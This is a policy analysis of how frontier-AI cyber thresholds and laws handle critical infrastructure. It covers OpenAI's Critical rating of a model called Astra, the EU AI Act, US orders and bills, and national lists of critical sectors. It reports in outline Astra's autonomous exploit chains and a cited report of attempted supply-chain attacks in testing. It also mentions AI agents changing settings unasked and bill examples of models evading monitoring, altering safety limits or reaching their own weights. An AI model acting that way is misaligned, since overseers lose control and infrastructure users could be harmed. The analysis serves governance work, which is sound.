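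All five abilities could matter in an attack on a power company, but none concerns what an attacker does after reaching the machinery. Zhou and colleagues built their tests of AI agents around this stage because a controller can accept a command without the physical process changing. If the worst case is a wrecked plant, the list may omit the attacker's hardest step. The list fits better if the worst case resembles NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread through ordinary business computers in 2017 and that the Forum cites as a precedent.

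### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

Axios reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High for cyber. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical. None of its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone above High. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model.

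The evidence came from automated benchmarks and from investigations led by human experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model gets the vulnerable program and a description of the fix, and must write a working exploit. It earns partial credit for 16 intermediate results and full credit if any of its five attempts runs code of its choice.

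OpenAI distrusted that score because Astra had probably seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. On these, Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used much less text. It also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit.

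Another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, tests whether models can find flaws in large browser engines. OpenAI ran a version with 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey.

The expert-led tests matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI gave Astra a hardened browser and operating system and looked for complete attacks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the experts supervised safety and checked the findings but could not suggest ideas. That restriction matters because the Critical threshold requires a model to work without human intervention.

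Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The investigators then discovered that the test version lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra adapted the exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control. Even the company that wrote the threshold evidently had trouble applying the term "hardened", although in this case the correction made the result stronger.

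OpenAI's overview of its cyber tests lists four public benchmarks, two internal ones, the browser and operating-system investigations, and outside testing by Irregular. It names no test on operational technology and does not mention industrial controllers, plant networks or physical processes. OpenAI may have run such a test separately, but it did not cite one as a reason for the designation.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold by meeting either of two conditions, and most of the published evidence supports the one about zero-day exploits. It is debatable whether a browser, an operating system and a few other widely used programs amount to "many" critical systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, complained that the framework says almost nothing about the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a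 threshold. As a result, OpenAI determined what "critical" meant in practice for Astra when it chose the systems.

OpenAI's public summary dropped the word "critical". OpenAI said that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many "well-protected systems", and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said nearly the same to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The summary describes the evidence better than the threshold does, since the evidence concerns strong defences and shows little about infrastructure.

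The designation still supports ranking severity by skill. OpenAI could test Astra before anyone outside the company could misuse it. Under a rule based on the target, it would have had nothing to measure at that stage. The test result also changed what OpenAI did. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. At release it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

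Browser and operating-system exploits also matter to plants, because an engineer who opens a malicious page on a laptop may later connect that laptop to the control network. The published tests do not establish what Astra could do once inside that network.

### A browser expert and a plant engineer

One model might be able to find unknown flaws in any browser but have no knowledge of industrial protocols, the rules by which supervisory computers and controllers exchange readings and commands. Another might be poor at hacking but able to analyze a plant as well as an experienced process engineer. It could identify which readings matter and predict which changes the control logic would undo and when the safety equipment would activate.

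The browser expert easily reaches OpenAI's High tier because it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It may also reach Critical, depending on whether several browsers count as many critical systems. The browser expert fits Anthropic's January wording, which lists "novel zero-day exploit chains" among its examples. It also fits Meta's second cyber outcome if the model works faster than the people who patch browsers.

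The plant-engineer model probably reaches none of OpenAI's tiers, because it finds no flaws and can't run an operation by itself. OpenAI's High tier covers models that remove bottlenecks by means "including" the two it lists, so one could argue that scarce engineering knowledge is also a bottleneck. But someone would have to test for this, and the overview of Astra's evaluations mentions no such test. The model doesn't fit Meta's outcomes either, which concern corporate networks, popular software and fraud.

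Google's level could apply, because it requires only that the model add enough expected harm through high-impact attacks, and advice on how a plant fails might do that. Anthropic's phrase about enhancing destructive attacks is loose enough to include such advice too. The vaguest thresholds are therefore the most likely to cover plant engineering knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who wants definitions a developer can check. The more precise thresholds leave it out because they were written with other skills in mind.

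Which model is more dangerous depends on what the attacker lacks. A criminal gang that wants ransom from as many companies as possible would choose the browser expert. The gang could lock a utility's billing system without understanding its equipment. If the gang reached an operator's computer, it might still do damage without a model's help, because control screens are designed to make equipment easy to operate.

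A group that has already found controllers exposed to the internet, like the intruders at the water utilities, doesn't need the browser expert, but advice from the plant engineer could help it make a more harmful and longer-lasting change. A well-funded intelligence service may already employ both kinds of specialist and gain less from either model. The Forum notes that company thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally don't address how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, although those groups may be able to do the most harm.

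The policies also rate each model separately, but an attacker can use models from two companies. One that is skilled at browser exploits could help the attacker get in, and another that knows plant engineering could explain what the attacker finds there. Neither company's tests would show this combined ability. A developer could estimate it better by testing its model with help that a real attacker might have, such as an engineer's advice or access to a controller from the start.

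The definition still does not need to rank severity by target. Understanding a plant is a capability, and a developer can test it as it tests exploit-writing, although the test needs a realistic process behind the controller. The definition could describe the skill as turning access to control equipment into a lasting physical change, without listing any sector. It would then cover a brewery's tanks as well as a town's water supply. This breadth is reasonable because the two may use the same controllers. The process knowledge differs, but a model that can keep a fermentation tank at the wrong temperature despite the control logic has shown much of the skill needed to disrupt a waterworks.

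## How regulators bring infrastructure into AI rules

Governments mention critical infrastructure in their AI rules far more often than companies do in their cyber thresholds, but they are concerned with several different problems. For example, AI could harm a town's waterworks in at least three ways. A hacker could use a model to break into the chlorine-dosing station. An AI system that the utility installed to monitor the chlorine could miss a bad reading. Or an AI agent doing routine work for a contractor could change a setting it wasn't asked to touch and cut off the water.

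Officials describe all of these as AI risk to infrastructure. A cyber hazard definition has to cover the hacker, because that case depends on what a model lets an attacker do. The chlorine monitor is a product safety matter, and the duties fall mainly on the companies that build and operate it. A hacker, a faulty monitor or an AI agent acting outside its instructions could each cause an outage, so a rule about outages can apply without anyone first judging how dangerous the model was.

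### Europe's description of cyber offence

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation and cyber offence. Appendix 1.4 describes cyber offence as the risk from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems (e.g. critical infrastructure)". Infrastructure is only an example, so attacks on other targets also count, and attacks on infrastructure don't trigger a stricter duty. The rest of the entry concerns attackers and their tools. A model adds to the risk if it makes attacks much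 easier to start or much more damaging, for instance by finding flaws and writing exploits automatically.

The Code's glossary makes this wording stricter than it looks, because it defines "including" as the start of an open-ended list whose items are the minimum. A signatory therefore has to consider attacks on critical systems, and studying only online fraud would not be enough. The glossary has no such rule for "e.g.", which introduces critical infrastructure as an example. A developer could argue that browsers and operating systems are critical systems too, test those, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and not test attacks on infrastructure. The EU's AI Office could fairly reply that signatories have to settle doubts about the appendix in good faith, by the probability and severity of the harm, and that leaving out power and water is hard to defend on severity.

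Once a risk is on the list, the developer has to write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again. The mention of infrastructure affects which scenarios a developer writes, but it does not move a model into a higher tier, because developers set their own tiers. The Code also requires test teams with relevant domain knowledge, so a developer that writes a scenario about a waterworks would struggle to test it without somebody who understands waterworks.

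Two of the Code's other lists also touch on industrial plants. One covers features of a model's surroundings that can create risk, such as access to "physical systems including critical infrastructure". This applies to the contractor's agent, where the danger comes from what the model can reach. The other list covers capabilities and has separate entries for offensive cyber skill and for the ability to control physical systems. The entry on physical systems might apply to a model with a plant engineer's knowledge but no hacking skill, which most company thresholds would not cover. Both lists are meant to guide the developer's own search for risks, and neither requires it to test for anything in particular.

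### AI that a plant installs

The AI Act deals with the chlorine monitor through Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI systems that their makers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its front, gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example.

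The intended use makes the system high-risk. A company that sells a language model inside a pressure alarm takes on duties it would not have if the same model drafted the utility's newsletter. It must manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs, let people oversee it and reach an appropriate standard of accuracy and cybersecurity. The utility must follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the system. These duties are not yet in force. Breaking the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version* gives the Act's maximum fine as €35 million or 7%, which applies to banned practices.

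These provisions do not cover a hacker's use of a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot does not become a safety component when a criminal asks it about chlorine pumps, because its maker never intended it for that job. The recital also excludes components that a plant uses solely for cybersecurity, so a tool that only watches the control network for intruders is outside this part of Annex III, even though its failure could let one in. The brewery's tank controls are also outside it because the entry doesn't mention food.

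The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers AI used in equipment such as pressure alarms, so it is a limited precedent for a tier of dangerous cyber capability. It is useful only as an example of legislators singling out particular functions within a plant, whereas SB 1047 used the general effect of losing the asset.

### Two days to report an outage

Infrastructure also appears in the Act's definition of a serious incident, Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. The definition covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The other outcomes that qualify are death or serious harm to health, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

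Two reporting duties use this definition. Article 73 applies to makers of high-risk systems such as the pressure alarm. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models and is the one that could cover a hacker's use of a chatbot. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance covers only Article 73.

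For general-purpose models, Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for the remaining kinds of harm. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. That may be long after the event, because an intrusion often leaves no sign of which model wrote the code used in it. The developer must also report if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

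The reporting deadlines in Measure 9.3 are the closest thing in the EU's AI rules to a severity tier for infrastructure, but they rank incidents by urgency. Infrastructure disruption must be reported sooner than a death, though few people would consider it worse. The measure gives no reason for this order. A plausible one is that authorities can still limit an outage while it spreads, by warning other utilities or bringing in water. The deadlines do not affect whether a developer may release a model. However, if a serious incident suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable, the developer may have to reassess its whole safety framework.

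The word "irreversible" is hard to interpret. Utilities usually restore service after a cyberattack, so on a literal reading the two-day limit would almost never apply. A looser reading would count lasting damage, such as wrecked pumps or a contaminated reservoir, even if water service resumed within a week. In another appendix, the Code describes hard-to-reverse risks as those causing changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". The AI Office might apply that test, although Measure 9.3 does not refer to it.

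The five-day limit would probably apply more often. If a model had helped the intruders at American Water, where billing stopped but the water kept flowing, its developer would have had little reason to report within two days but would probably have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The Code also handles a campaign against many small utilities better than SB 53's single-incident test does, because a signatory may add similar incidents to its report on the first one.

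### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covers both hacking and critical infrastructure but mostly treats them separately.

Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. One example was a model that enabled powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws "against a wide range of potential targets of cyber attacks". Because the example requires a wide range of targets, a model that understood only a single manufacturer's pump controllers probably would not fit this example, however much harm it could do.

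Developers of these models had to report to the government on their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the results had to cover several subjects, including the discovery of software flaws and the writing of exploits. The list did not mention industrial controls, but it included the use of software "to influence real or virtual events", which could cover operating a pump. In the meantime the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer could have to report before anyone had measured its model's cyber skill.

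Section 4.3 of Executive Order 14110 covered critical infrastructure. It gave regulators 90 days to assess how the use of AI in each sector might expose infrastructure to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to write safety guidelines for owners and operators, and White House officials then had 240 days to take steps to make them compulsory. The section did not affect which models counted as dual-use.

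The order told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI systems could produce outputs that pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure or energy security. The department also had to develop guardrails against these threats. Such tests could in principle have detected a model able to explain how to keep an industrial process in a dangerous state. But the order did not make the test results part of its definition of a dual-use model, so a bad score would not by itself have imposed any duty on the developer.

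The Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for critical infrastructure operators in April 2024. They sort the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and failures in the design or use of those systems. Operators such as water utilities can use the advice to prepare for better-equipped intruders, but they have no control over what an AI model will help those intruders do.

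The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The guidelines had not become mandatory by then.

Federal advice to plants continued under the new administration. In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and other partners published voluntary principles for adding AI to operational technology. The agencies urge operators to understand the risks before installing AI, keep people in charge of decisions and plan for AI failures. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions in a plant, which is the same problem as in the chlorine monitor example.

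### American measures since 2025

The next order on frontier models, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, treated infrastructure differently. It told agencies to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends on a model's skill, with no mention of any type of target. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't tell whether any of them involves an industrial controller.

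The order requires agencies to make defensive tools easier to get for infrastructure operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". These tools can include covered frontier models. Developers and the government can also choose trusted partners for early access, partly to strengthen the security of infrastructure. A model's high rating for cyber skill can therefore be a reason to give a water utility access to it sooner.

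The order puts few demands on developers. They can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if large developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the federal approach has not been entirely voluntary for developers.

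New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of "catastrophic risk" as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act originally had its own test of "critical harm", which an amendment replaced, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). SB 53 has no infrastructure condition, so New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has none either. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the two laws, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), includes a row headed "Infrastructure", but it is about publicly funded computing.

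Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, describes SB 315 and the other two laws as "closely related". SB 315 therefore probably has no separate infrastructure tier, although related laws can differ in individual clauses.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, would define catastrophic risk by casualties or property damage and by the model's conduct. The summary of the bill does not mention attacks on infrastructure, but one change from SB 53 is relevant to them. SB 53 covers unsupervised cyberattacks, and the bill would also cover a model that helps people develop or release a "cyber weapon" if that help is not otherwise publicly available.

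The federal bill could therefore cover a gang that blacked out a city with code written by a model, if the damage was great enough, whereas SB 53 probably would not. Much would depend on what counts as a cyber weapon. Malware that trips breakers seems to count, but advice on changing the settings of an exposed controller, like those at the American water utilities in 2026, is a much less clear case.

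The consequences would go beyond reporting, since the largest developers would need ongoing assessment by licensed outside verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These provisions may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the new text had not appeared by 26 November.

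Another federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), was introduced in the U.S. House in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would let Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents, including loss of control. Loss of control means that, outside structured testing, a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. One of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context". As in the European Code, infrastructure is only an example, so a system that disobeyed anywhere else in pursuit of an unintended goal would also count.

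It is less clear whether the bill would cover an attack by a hacker using a model. The developer presumably did not intend the hacker's goal, so a literal reader could call a successful attack on a waterworks a loss of control even if the model did just what its user asked. The drafters probably had in mind models acting against instructions, since their other examples are models that evade monitoring, change their own safety restrictions or gain access to their own weights. The distinction matters because a developer would have to report a covered incident within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

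The bill also requires Homeland Security, when it writes its rules, to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under SB 1047, developers were to consider the same risk. If utilities come to rely on one company's model to run their plants, an order to stop that model could affect all of them on the same day. The effect on the water supply would depend on how many could still run their pumps by hand.

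## Using national lists of critical sectors in a hazard definition

A hazard definition that uses the term "critical infrastructure" has to explain what it covers, and the quickest way is to point to a definition or list that a government already uses. The EU's AI Act does this, while SB 1047 has its own definition, with no list of sectors. Borrowing a definition avoids a long argument, but it also brings in choices that officials made for a different purpose, including how large an organisation must be to count.

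### What the lists contain

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The definition covers physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) calls it the most commonly cited statutory definition and notes that other laws often incorporate it by reference.

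The sixteen sectors are a separate list, which President Obama set out in a 2013 directive. They are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear sites, transport, and water. The directive gave each sector a federal agency to coordinate its security preparations, according to FedVTE's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a government training page.

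The commercial facilities sector fits poorly in a cyber hazard definition. FEMA's *Critical Infrastructure Sector Descriptions* defines it as places where large numbers of people gather, and its subsectors include gaming, retail and sports leagues. A summary by North Carolina Central University adds zoos and RV parks. The definition is useful for planning against physical attacks on crowds, but most of these places could lose their computers for a week without endangering anyone.

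The European Union's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers hazards of every kind, from floods to sabotage. It defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". Essential services are those crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The annex lists eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

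National governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the "critical entities" within those sectors, the operators whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. The directive sets no fixed size threshold, so governments weigh the number of users, the operator's market share, the available alternatives and the area affected, and make allowance for isolated places such as islands and mountain regions.

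A second directive, NIS2, covers cybersecurity in a wider range of sectors. *NIS 2 Directive Annex 1* lists "sectors of high criticality", including water and cloud computing. Another annex adds sectors that the CER Directive leaves out, such as postal services and car manufacturing. NIS2 generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million, but it covers a few kinds of provider of any size.

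Britain has two lists of critical sectors. The government uses one, which names thirteen sectors of critical national infrastructure, for planning and protective advice. The other is in the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which impose security duties on operators in energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, and on online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, but this did not impose any duties on them under the NIS Regulations.

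The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close that gap. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the cut-offs at 1 megawatt of computing load for most data centres and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. The bill was not yet law in October 2026. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI-related incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

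Singapore defines critical infrastructure at a much finer scale. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2018 lists essential services, and a commissioner then designates individual computers or computer systems that those services can't run without. In October 2026 parliament added a licensing law for data centres. According to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026), about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, and operators face fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of their Singapore turnover.

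### The one line in the AI Act

Article 3(62) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines critical infrastructure by reference to Article 2(4) of the CER Directive. Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this wording unchanged. This definition determines which outages count as serious incidents under the Act. It presumably also applies to mentions of critical infrastructure in the Code of Practice, which was written under the Act.

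The AI Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure but not the process by which governments choose critical entities. A pump at a village waterworks is necessary for supplying drinking water, and the annex lists drinking-water suppliers without a minimum size. The pump therefore plausibly counts as critical infrastructure under the AI Act, even if the national government never designates the waterworks and no cyber regulator supervises it.

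A supply serving a few hundred villagers is certainly crucial to them, and the definition has no threshold that would exclude them, though someone could object that the supply isn't crucial to any "vital societal function". The word "serious" in the Act's incident definition may instead exclude incidents at supplies this small.

The boundary is also unclear for activities that governments would not usually call vital. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) lists essential services for the directive, including large-scale industrial food production. A big brewery would fit that description, since European food law treats drink as food. But under the regulation's preamble, a listed activity counts only if it also meets the general definition of an essential service, which beer probably would not. The preamble also limits essential services to the kinds of organisation in the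 annex, which excludes car plants. Member states can add to the list of services, however, so "critical infrastructure" in the AI Act could come to cover slightly more in one country than in another.

### Lists for planners and regulators

The American list exists mainly to organise help. CISA and other agencies run voluntary partnerships with each sector, share information about threats and offer some free security services. For this purpose, including too many organisations does little harm, because a casino that receives an unnecessary bulletin can ignore it. If an AI developer used the same list to define a severity tier, a model that helped criminals steal from a casino's loyalty scheme could be placed in the same tier as one that helped them cut off a city's water.

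The European and British regulations impose duties. Under the CER Directive, for instance, a critical entity must assess its risks and normally send a first notice of a serious disruption within 24 hours. Cut-offs in laws like these partly reflect what a small organisation can manage. A village waterworks run by three people may be exempt because the paperwork would overwhelm them, but that doesn't mean losing the water would be harmless.

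Officials sometimes connect size with harm. In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule, which included a size threshold, that would require many infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA justified the threshold on the grounds that attackers are more likely to target larger organisations and that attacks on them have worse consequences. The first reason looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when intruders reached controllers at many small water utilities.

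Governments that needed to rank infrastructure by harm have usually added a test beyond the sector list. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US government's national asset database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, after officials asked the states for nominations. The database included nuclear plants and dams, but also petting zoos and water parks. In 2007 Congress required a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. From 2009 officials judged nominations by expected deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation and the effect on national security.

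That list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top level. These criteria come much closer to a severity tier than the sixteen sectors do, but CISA and others told government auditors that the resulting list was of little use. Several states said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed. An AI developer would face the same problem with less information about the plants.

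The EU added a similar condition to its plan for responding to large disruptions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 25 June 2024* (2024) covers disruptions of critical infrastructure only if they have "significant cross-border relevance".

### Six organisations under three regimes

The table below classifies a 600-bed hospital, a waterworks with three staff that serves 800 people, and four large companies. In the British case, the hospital belongs to the National Health Service. For the United States, "reporting" refers to CISA's proposed rule, on which officials were still seeking comments in early 2026. In the European and British columns, "50 staff" means the NIS2 size test, which an organisation can also meet through its finances.

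| Organisation | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | Listed sector. Reporting from 100 beds | CER: listed, if the government designates it. NIS2: yes, from 50 staff | NIS Regulations: yes, whatever the size of the NHS trust |
| Village water supply | Listed sector. No reporting: the cut-off is above 3,300 people | CER: listed, but designation unlikely. NIS2: normally too small | No: the cut-off is 200,000 people |
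| Casino | Listed sector (commercial facilities). Reporting if above the small-business limit | CER: no. NIS2: no | No |
| Car plant | Listed sector (critical manufacturing). Reporting at any size | CER: no. NIS2: yes, from 50 staff | No |
| Cloud provider | Listed sector (information technology). Reporting if above the small-business limit | CER: listed, but with no operator duties under the directive. NIS2: yes, from 50 staff | Yes, from 50 staff. The bill would add its data centres from 1 megawatt |
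| Supermarket chain | Listed sector (food, and retail under commercial facilities). Reporting if above the small-business limit | CER: no, because it isn't exclusively a wholesaler or producer. NIS2: possibly, through wholesale distribution | NIS Regulations: no, although food is a critical national infrastructure sector |

All six organisations belong to a listed American sector, but the British regulations cover only the hospital and the cloud provider. The European directives differ on whether the car plant is covered. If a carmaker suffered the same attack at factories in Michigan and the English Midlands, a definition that followed national lists would rate the two attacks differently.

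A drafter could avoid this by counting only organisations that every regime covers, but that would exclude the village waterworks and keep the cloud provider. Counting anything that appears on any list would include the casino. The drafter could also apply one country's list everywhere, which would at least give consistent answers, though other governments may not like it.

For the United States, the scope of the tier depends on which text the drafter borrows. "Critical infrastructure as defined in US law" and "the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors" sound interchangeable but produce very different tiers. A single casino belongs to a critical sector, but the statutory definition would probably exclude it, because it is hardly "so vital to the United States" that its loss would be debilitating. The same probably goes for a village water supply.

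National definitions of an essential service can set different conditions. Fraunhofer's *Essential Service*, a collection of national wordings, shows that Kosovo counts a service as essential only if it depends on network and information systems. Italy's definition has no such condition.

### A billing server at a waterworks

The lists also differ in whether they classify sectors, operators, assets or services. After a cyberattack in 2024, American Water paused billing but kept supplying water. If a list classifies sectors or operators, an attack on the company's billing server is an attack on critical infrastructure, because the server belongs to a water company. If it classifies assets, the server probably doesn't count as critical, since the company kept supplying water without it. If it classifies services, no critical service was lost.

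CISA's proposed reporting rule identifies critical infrastructure by operator, while the American statute and the AI Act identify it by asset. Singapore's approach would identify it by individual computer. Officials can divide assets up in different ways. For the American database, San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually. A developer counting how many critical assets a model could disrupt would have got very different totals in the two cities.

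A national list of critical sectors makes operators easier for regulators to identify, but it is both too broad and too narrow for ranking harm. It covers an operator's billing server but misses a supplier outside the sector whose failure would stop the service. The British government cited an attack on the pathology firm Synnovis that led hospitals to cancel about 11,000 appointments, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The bill would let regulators designate "critical suppliers", but they would have to identify such a firm before it is attacked.

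### When the list changes

A drafter who cites a national list of critical sectors must decide whether the definition will follow later changes to that list. President Clinton's 1998 directive limited critical infrastructure to systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". The sixteen sectors the US later designated cover far more. In Britain, a pending bill would add companies that remotely control 300 megawatts or more of electricity demand from devices such as car chargers and heat pumps. That business barely existed when the term "critical infrastructure" came into use. EU governments must review their lists of critical entities at least every four years.

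If a hazard definition cites a national list, including any later changes, a model could move into a higher tier because a minister added data centres to the list, even though the model had not changed. Some AI developers' own data centres might also become critical infrastructure, since a large training centre uses far more than Britain's proposed threshold of 10 megawatts. That may be the right result, but someone writing rules about data centres would have decided it.

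Citing the list as it stood on a certain date keeps the definition from changing unexpectedly, but the cited list slowly goes out of date. A developer is probably still safer doing this and reviewing the citation when it reviews its thresholds. Companies revise their policies often enough for this to work, but legislatures are slower, so a statute that fixes the list could be outdated for years.

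### Functions in place of sectors

The alternative is to list the functions society depends on. Soon after its founding in 2018, CISA drew up 55 National Critical Functions, grouped under connect, distribute, manage and supply. They include supplying water, generating electricity and providing medical care. CISA's definition reuses much of the statutory wording to cover functions "so vital" that their disruption, corruption or dysfunction would be debilitating. The Congressional Research Service links this approach to a broader move in US policy towards keeping services going when particular assets fail.

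Basing a hazard definition on functions solves several of the problems above. The Synnovis attack counts because patients lost medical care, regardless of who owned the computers. The billing server at American Water is excluded, and so is the casino, because gambling isn't one of the functions. Losses can also be added up across operators. If attackers cut off water to fifty small towns, each waterworks may be below any size threshold, but the total number of people without water may be large.

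CISA's National Critical Functions are no better than the sectors at excluding trivial cases. The list includes the manufacture of equipment, which covers a car plant. CISA made the list to analyse how systems depend on one another, so it sets no threshold to separate a single village losing its water from a severe disruption of the supply.

A usable definition would therefore need to name the function and the amount lost, for example drinking water for a given number of people for a given number of days. The CER Directive's criteria for critical entities are a starting point, since they include the number of users, the duration of the disruption and the availability of alternatives. A drafter would still have to choose the numbers, and a developer would still have to guess whether a model could help cause a loss that large, but the guess would at least be about the harm itself.

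### What lists are good for

Supporters of sector lists can reply that this precision would mean losing some advantages of the lists. The lists are public, so anyone can look up whether drinking water is on one. The American statutory definition has lasted for 25 years, and the Congressional Research Service says its wide use has given companies some predictability. The sector list has also lasted. Congress ordered a review of it in a defence law for 2021 (CISA, 2023), and it still had sixteen sectors in March 2026.

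Courts and regulators also have experience applying these terms. American sentencing guidelines allow a longer sentence for hacking that significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or was meant to, and judges decide case by case what qualifies. The guidelines thus already use the term to define a severity tier, but the victim's sector alone is not enough, because the actual or intended disruption must also be significant.

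The nearest precedent for borrowing a sector-based list comes from the pandemic. In March 2020 CISA published advice on which infrastructure workers should be exempt from workplace closures, and some states gave it legal force by writing it into their own orders. Those states had a workable rule within weeks, but labour groups and local authorities contested some employers' claims to be critical, and state and local officials had to settle the disputes. Under an AI company's safety policy, the developer would itself decide what counts as critical, at least at first, while it had a product waiting for release.

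The lists are more settled and better enforced under the older laws than under the newer ones. EU governments had only just reached the deadline for choosing their critical entities in July 2026, and the directive's main duties start ten months after an operator is notified. The American reporting rule and the British bill were both unfinished. The sector names are public, but less is published about which operators are covered. The American priority list is classified, and EU governments may report their thresholds to the Commission in aggregated form.

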